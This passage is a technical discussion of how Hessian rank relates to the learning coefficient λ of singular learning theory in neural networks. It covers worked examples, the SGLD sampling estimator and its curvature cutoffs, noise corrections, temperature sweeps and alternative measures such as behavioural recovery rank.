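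With a finite dataset, the same direction is exactly flat until t reaches the smallest |x| in the data, which is typically about 0.001 for a thousand examples. More generally, the squared error of a ReLU network on a finite dataset is a polynomial in the weights as long as no unit switches on or off for any example. Both bounds therefore hold at a minimum where no unit's input is exactly zero on any example. But they describe only the region before the first switch, and a sampler that estimates λ may move well beyond it.

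λ can have an exact value even without analyticity, and Kurumadani credits Aoyagi with deriving it for ReLU networks. However, a zero difference no longer proves that the null directions are exactly flat. A standard example is the smooth but non-analytic function g(y) = e^(−1/y²), with g(0) = 0. It is positive everywhere except at y = 0, but the region where it is below ε shrinks more slowly than any power of ε, so λ_g = 0.

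### Comparisons in GELU and ReLU networks

Muta and Imaizumi also compared Hessian eigenvalues with sampled estimates of λ in nonlinear networks. The networks had three inputs, one output and either a single hidden layer of 5 or 10 units or five hidden layers of 3 to 7 units. Muta and Imaizumi constructed five settings of the weights at which each network outputs zero, instead of training the networks. In these settings, every unit in the last hidden layer has either zero incoming weights or a zero outgoing weight.

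One of these settings can be solved by hand. If two of the five hidden units in the GELU network have zero incoming weights and the other three have zero outgoing weights, the Hessian has rank 6. The first two units can move so that their linear effects cancel, which gives three null directions, but the second-order terms of GELU do not cancel. The loss is therefore quartic along these directions, and λ is 3 + 3/4 = 3.75 for typical values of the remaining weights. The other 11 null directions are exactly flat. An estimate of λ would need an error well below 3/4 to reveal the quartic directions.

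The GELU eigenvalues decayed gradually, so the rank was hard to determine. Muta and Imaizumi found that twice the estimated λ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues, and they suggest using it to decide which eigenvalues to ignore. This is reasonable for separating strong curvature from weak, but the theorem's count includes every positive eigenvalue, however small. If the small eigenvalues are truly positive, an estimate of 2λ below the total number of positive eigenvalues must be too low, perhaps because the sampler treats weak curvature as flat.

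For ReLU networks, the authors report that the results do not clearly support the bound. The constructed weights are a difficult case because a unit with zero incoming weights and no bias is at its kink for every example. On a finite sample, the loss is generally a different quadratic on each side, so no single Hessian describes it. A program that sets the ReLU's derivative at zero to 0 would compute zero curvature for these incoming weights, even though the loss rises quadratically when they change.

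### Trace and top eigenvalue in trained networks

Studies of trained networks have mostly compared λ with summaries of the Hessian other than its rank. Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights on sequences of examples from random linear regression problems. The network had to infer each problem from the earlier examples and predict the next output. Plateaus in the estimated λ divided training into five stages, most of which coincided with changes in the network's behaviour or internal structure.

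They also tracked the Hessian's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) and its largest eigenvalues, which showed only one of the four boundaries between stages. Around step 20,000, these curvature measures began to fall while the estimated λ kept rising. Later both fell, until the curvature began to rise again around step 120,000.

This is good evidence that λ responds to something the trace and top eigenvalues do not, but neither determines the rank. In the two-weight network, the minima (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) have the same rank and the same λ, but the trace is 4 at the first and about 20,000 at the second. The rank can also change while the trace barely does. When η is small, replacing ηy² by y⁴ in the loss x² + ηy² lowers the trace only from 2 + 2η to 2, but the rank falls from 2 to 1 and λ from 1 to 3/4. The experiment therefore does not show whether the null directions at any stage were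 exactly flat or higher-order. Also, the bounds apply at minima, and most of the checkpoints were not at minima.

*NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra et al., 2024) tracks the estimated learning coefficient λ and the Hessian trace in classifiers trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The estimated λ levelled off during training while the trace kept falling. Because the loss was cross-entropy, a shrinking Hessian can explain the falling trace without any change in rank.

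A direct test on a trained network would need the rank and λ for the same loss, data and weights. The behavioural loss would provide an exact minimum, but both quantities are difficult to measure in large networks. *The Expected Loss of Preconditioned Langevin Dynamics Reveals the Hessian Rank* (2024) estimates the rank from the average loss while random noise moves the weights. In linear networks with ranks from 64 to 65,536, its typical error was 0.3% to 6.9%, compared with 12% to 19% for an earlier method.

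Estimators of λ also use the average loss under noise, so the two measurements can share errors. If noise of a given size makes a weakly curved direction look flat, both numbers will be too low, and their difference may still look like zero. Getting the rank from the eigenvalues of G is safer for this test.

Sampling noise is another obstacle. For the regression transformer, repeated estimates of λ with different random seeds had an average standard deviation of 4.2, which is about as much as 17 separate quartic directions would add to λ.

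## How data, temperature and sampling decide what counts as flat

Comparing the Hessian rank with λ in a trained network requires an estimate of λ. The usual method, from Lau and colleagues, moves the weights at random around the minimum and measures the average rise in loss. The estimate depends on how far and how long the weights move, so the same direction can count as flat in one run and curved in another.

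### The sampling estimator

The method draws weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²).

Here n is the number of training examples and β is an adjustable factor. Their product nβ is the inverse temperature, and a larger value confines the samples to lower loss. The second term is a Gaussian pull of strength γ that keeps the samples near the minimum w*. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), works as follows:

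1. Start at w*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data.
3. Move the weights by (ρ/2)·(−nβ∇L − γ(w − w*)), where ρ is the step size, and add Gaussian noise of variance ρ to each weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times and discard the early part, called the burn-in.
5. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract L(w*) and multiply by nβ.

Multiplying by nβ makes the result independent of temperature in simple cases. If the loss is w^p for an even power p, and there is no pull, integration by parts gives an average loss of 1/(p·nβ). Multiplying this by nβ gives 1/p, so a quadratic direction contributes 1/2 and a quartic one 1/4, the same values as in the volume calculation.

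Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples. Chen and Murfet (2025) note in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that the underlying theorem also allows other constant multiples of 1/log n. Researchers often choose a smaller nβ because the sampler then behaves better.

### Two cutoffs

Suppose the loss along one direction is ½hw². The sampling distribution is then a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ), so the average loss is ½h/(nβh + γ). Multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

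½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

The contribution rises from near zero when h is far below γ/(nβ) to near 1/2 when h is far above it, and is exactly 1/4 at h = γ/(nβ). The estimator therefore has a curvature threshold, as numerical rank does, though its threshold is gradual.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01 for transformers with 2.65 million weights, which puts the half-way point at about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

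This calculation assumes that the sampler has run long enough to forget its starting point. Each chain in these experiments had 4,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁵, of which the first 2,500 were burn-in. In the quadratic model, a chain that starts at the minimum has reached only a fraction

1 − exp(−ρt·(nβh + γ))

of the final contribution after t steps. By the end of the chain, ρt is 0.2. The fraction reaches one half at h ≈ 0.12, or at h ≈ 0.14 if one averages over the steps that were kept. At h ≈ 0.33, the weight's relaxation time (the time it takes to lose most of its memory of the start) equals the whole length of the chain. The chain thus sets a cutoff several hundred times coarser than the pull does.

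These figures use the update from Lau and colleagues. Carroll and colleagues adopted it, but they print it with plus signs before the gradient and the pull, and with γ/2 in place of γ. Taken literally, the plus signs would move the weights toward higher loss.

The pull itself has little effect in so short a run. In an exactly flat direction, the weight moves about 0.45 from its starting point in 4,000 steps. If only the pull limited it, it would spread to a distance of about 10, but reaching that wider distribution would take millions of steps.

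A short chain can even reverse the order of two minima. For x² + 0.01y², the y-direction would contribute 0.49 after a very long run but only about 0.05 with these settings. For x² + y⁴, the sampler soon reaches points where y⁴ is steep, so y contributes close to its full 0.25. The estimates are about 0.55 and 0.75, although the true values are 1 and 0.75.

### The range of curvatures one chain can cover

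Smaller steps would not solve this problem, and larger ones soon make the sampler unstable. If h exceeds about 4/(ρ·nβ), each step lands farther from the minimum than the last, and the weights diverge. At any step size and temperature, the largest stable curvature is only about 6T times the curvature of a direction that reaches half its contribution in T steps.

For 4,000 steps, the ratio is about 23,000. The recurrent networks of Huang and colleagues had curvatures spanning nine orders of magnitude, a range that would require more than 100 million steps in the quadratic model. Raising nβ does not help once the step size is at its stability limit, because the step size must then shrink by the same factor.

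Checking whether the sampled losses have levelled off can miss a serious underestimate. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is far too low. Carroll and colleagues measured the drift within the kept part of their chains and found it below 1% in 16 of 25 checkpoints. But a thousand directions of curvature 0.001, sampled with Carroll and colleagues' settings, would contribute about 2 to the estimate at the end of the burn-in and 3 at the end of the chain, compared with 375 in the long run. If the whole estimate were 200, that rise of 1 would be a drift of only half a percent.

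This matters a great deal for the comparison with the rank, which depends on the value of λ itself, but less for Carroll and colleagues, who compared networks with one another under the same settings.

### Accuracy where λ is known

Deep linear networks provide a check on estimates of λ because their λ is known exactly. Lau and colleagues generated networks with about a thousand to 100 million weights and found that the estimates closely followed the theoretical values. However, those values were the smallest λ at any global minimum, and the minimum they sampled around could have a larger λ.

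In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) removed this ambiguity by constructing minima whose own coefficients they could calculate. They compared five samplers at the most degenerate minima, where many sets of minima cross, and at more typical ones.

Two adaptive versions of SGLD, one scaled like the optimiser RMSProp and the other like Adam, did best at the most degenerate minima of large networks. They gave accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers and varied less between runs. RMSProp scaling gives weights with small gradients longer steps, so a chain can cover a wider range of curvatures if the shallow directions line up with individual weights. Plain SGLD reached an average error near zero only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs diverged.

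In networks of up to about 10,000 weights, where both typical minima and the most degenerate ones could be tested, two samplers with momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT, gave the best estimates of λ. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated λ at typical minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates.

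They recommend the RMSProp version partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, it returns huge values or none at all, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number. They saw the same behaviour in a small language model, where no true value is available for comparison.

The benchmark does not cover all three kinds of null or nearly null direction. In deep linear networks, λ always equals half the local codimension, the number of directions that lead away from the set of minima. For x² + y⁴, half the codimension is 1 but λ is 3/4, so such a minimum cannot occur in the benchmark. Hitchcock and Hoogland also kept the random changes of basis mild for numerical stability, which makes very weak curvature unlikely. Good results therefore show that a sampler handles exactly flat directions and crossings, but not that it would assign 1/4 to an isolated quartic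 direction or 1/2 to a weakly curved one.

These samplers also lack a general proof of convergence. The standard proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, but the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient can grow faster when N > 1. On w⁴, with the settings of Carroll and colleagues, a chain that strayed beyond w ≈ 26 would overshoot further at every step. A chain is extremely unlikely to stray that far in this case, but the safety margin is smaller for steeper polynomials in many weights.

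### Noise in the measured loss

The estimator subtracts L(w*), which is a sensible baseline only if w* is a minimum. Another version needs no baseline because it uses the variance of the loss. At low temperature, (nβ)² times this variance also tends to λ. But programs usually measure the loss on a random batch, so it fluctuates even if the weights stay still, and the factor (nβ)² magnifies the fluctuation.

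*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) measures the loss on several fresh batches at each sampled setting of the weights. The method estimates the noise from the spread among these batches and subtracts it. In a test with L = w² and nβ = 10,000, where the true λ is 1/2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 raised the uncorrected estimate to 6.8. The corrected estimate was 0.58, close to the 0.55 expected for that step size.

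In five ReLU networks trained on MNIST, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance after 40 epochs (passes through the training data). Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected value fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected value rose from 180 to 228, an increase that the noise had hidden. The size of the increase depended on how tightly the pull held the weights, and Cai does not interpret these values as λ.

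One reason for this caution is that the networks were still training. If the loss has gradient g and no curvature, the variance version gives (nβ)²|g|²/γ after a long run, and the version with a baseline gives the negative of that. With nβ = 30, γ = 0.01 and |g| = 0.01, the two estimates are 9 and −9. At epoch 1 of the MNIST runs, they were about 1,385 and −3,161. The behavioural loss avoids this error because its gradient at the trained weights is zero. Neither the behavioural loss nor the noise correction makes up for a chain that is too short.

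### A learning coefficient for each loss scale

So far the cutoffs have looked like defects of the sampler. Bushnaq and colleagues turn the dependence on scale into a definition. Instead of letting the tolerance ε go to zero, they define

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε,

which is the local slope of log V against log ε. They call 2λ(ε), computed for the behavioural loss, the *effective parameter count* at noise scale ε.

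Their example is L = c²w² + w⁴ with a small c. If w is the edge of the region where the loss is below ε, the definition gives

λ(ε) = (c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²).

λ(ε) is close to 1/4, as for a quartic direction, when w is much larger than c, and close to 1/2 when w is much smaller. The two terms of the loss both equal c⁴ at w = c, so the change happens at a tolerance ε of about c⁴. The c^(1/4) printed in the paper is a slip. For c = 0.1, λ(ε) is 0.26 at ε = 10⁻², 0.36 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.495 at 10⁻⁶.

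The sampling estimator measures nearly the same thing. Without the pull and with perfect sampling, its expected value is an average of λ(ε) over all tolerances, with weights proportional to e^(−nβε)·V(ε), which are largest near ε = λ/(nβ). This tolerance can be high in a large network. For example, an estimate of 60 at nβ = 30 means that the sampled parameters have an average loss 2 above the minimum.

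### Sweeping the temperature

Since nβ sets the loss scale, one can repeat the estimate at several values of nβ and plot the results. The table gives the values that perfect sampling with γ = 0.01 would produce.

| Loss | nβ = 1 | nβ = 100 | nβ = 10⁴ | nβ = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no dependence on w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w⁴ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01w² | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01w² + w⁴ | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
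| x²y² | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| (ab − 0.001)² | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| (ab − 1)² | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An exactly flat direction gives a horizontal line at 0, and a quartic direction gives one at 1/4. For a weakly curved direction, the line rises to 1/2 as the loss falls, starting from 0 or, if quartic terms dominate at larger distances, from a plateau at 1/4. A direction that stays at 1/4 down to the lowest loss in the sweep could therefore still be weakly curved at lower losses.

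At crossings, the estimated learning coefficient approaches its limit very slowly. For x²y², where the limit is 1/2, Cai's formula gives an estimate of roughly 1/2 − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.58). Even with perfect sampling, nβ would have to be about 10³⁸ for the estimate to reach 0.49. The sampler may therefore not be the cause of some of the underestimation at the most degenerate minima of a linear network.

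The last three rows also show that the sweep alone does not separate the cases in the two-weight network, where λ is 1/2 for every s and the curves differ by less than 0.1. Separating them requires another comparison with the Hessian, this time at a matching scale. One can sum ½·nβh/(nβh + γ) over all eigenvalues h instead of counting those above a threshold. The sum is the estimate that curvature alone would produce, and a sampled value above it suggests higher-order terms.

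The network with s = 0.001 has eigenvalues 0.004 and 0. At nβ = 100, the prediction from these eigenvalues is 0.49 and sampling gives 0.44, so there is no excess over the prediction. With s = 0, the prediction is 0 but sampling still gives 0.44, and this excess reveals the crossing. At nβ = 1, the prediction for the network with s = 0.001 is only 0.14, but sampling gives 0.41. At that temperature, the samples range so widely that the gap between the two branches of minima no longer matters, and the regular direction behaves like part of a crossing.

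In a real network, the estimate sums contributions from all directions, so a smooth spectrum makes it change smoothly with nβ. With the power-law tail that Meterez and colleagues found, the estimate keeps growing as nβ rises, just as the numerical rank grows when its threshold falls. A plateau would suggest a gap in the spectrum, but the length of the sampling chain can also produce one, so a plateau is trustworthy only if it remains with longer chains.

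### Rare patterns in the data

The data also affect this threshold, because a weight that matters for only one example in 10,000 may have an average curvature of 10⁻⁴. After a long run with γ = 0.01, such a weight contributes about 0.12 at nβ = 30 and 0.48 at nβ = 3,000.

Chen and Murfet extend this idea to language models by decomposing the distribution of token sequences into patterns they call modes, ordered by size. Under assumptions about how the model responds to small modes, they prove that estimates of λ are insensitive to modes below a threshold. The estimate then describes the network's loss on a simplified version of the data. This could explain why estimates are often stable in networks that have not reached a minimum of the full loss, since those networks may be close to a minimum of the simplified loss. They describe the inverse temperature as a resolution dial because raising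 it makes the estimate sensitive to smaller modes.

### Does exactness matter?

Singular learning theory defines λ in the limit of infinite data, where any positive curvature counts in full. Bushnaq and colleagues object that trained networks never reach this limit. Training stops after finitely many steps and leaves some noise in the weights. Two networks that differ only by this noise should count as the same, but an exact coefficient treats them as different.

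This objection is strong because data are finite. For L = 10⁻⁴w² + w⁴, the quadratic term starts to matter only when nβ reaches about 10⁸. With β = 1 and a million examples, a Bayesian model would behave as though the loss were quartic in w, and a learning coefficient of 1/4 would predict its behaviour better than the true value of 1/2.

Before the idea was used in deep learning, James Sethna and other physicists in the 2000s described many scientific models, especially in systems biology, as *sloppy*, meaning that their curvatures spread over many orders of magnitude, roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap. Such a model can still be regular. For example, fitting a cubic polynomial by squared error to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives a Hessian with eigenvalues of about 3.0, 0.34, 0.013 and 0.0002. None of these is zero, and λ is exactly 2. Yet with nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01,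 the sampling estimate would be 1.67 after a very long run and about 0.93 with the chains of Carroll and colleagues. Someone who saw only the second estimate might conclude that the model was highly singular.

Matveev and colleagues argue that exact symmetry is "too narrow" for understanding a network's performance, and propose a measure that doesn't depend on it. They take the displacement of the trained weights from a reference point, such as the initial weights, and keep only its components along the k leading eigenvectors of the behavioural Hessian. The *behavioural recovery rank* is the smallest k for which the resulting network performs within a chosen tolerance.

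The experiments used student networks of different widths trained to imitate a fixed teacher. Each extra hidden unit added 21 weights. The recovery rank grew by 10.8 directions per added unit while the student was narrower than the teacher, but by only 1.7 beyond the teacher's width. Most of the weights added beyond that width were therefore unnecessary at the tolerance used, though no one had shown that any direction was exactly flat. The slowdown did not appear at tight tolerances. On MNIST, the rank kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of weights but remained a small fraction of that number.

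The recovery rank measures how much of the trained solution is needed, but it doesn't distinguish whether the directions left out are exactly flat, quartic or weakly curved. Some may even have substantial curvature but only a small displacement along them. The rank also depends on the order of the eigenvectors. Sorting them by curvature times squared displacement roughly halved the rank in the teacher experiment.

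The best argument for the exact definition is that it does not depend on such choices. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, but Lau and colleagues stress that this holds only because ε goes to zero. At a fixed ε, changing coordinates can change the result. For example, the loss w² has λ(ε) = 1/2 at every ε, but if we write w = v + v³ and measure volume in v, λ(ε) is about 1/6 when ε is large. Rescaling ReLU units likewise changes the leading eigenvectors that Matveev and colleagues use, although the network computes the same function. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that choosing ε is an open problem. They suggest basing it on the question at hand, for example on how much the loss varies between networks trained from different random seeds.

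Exactness also has observable consequences. Two networks that look equally degenerate on a million examples can differ on a billion, because the weakly curved directions of one start to contribute as the data grows. A temperature sweep can reveal such a difference early if a direction's contribution starts to rise as nβ increases. But it cannot prove that the direction is exactly flat. With γ = 0.01, a contribution that stays near zero up to nβ = 10⁶ is still consistent with any curvature well below 10⁻⁸.
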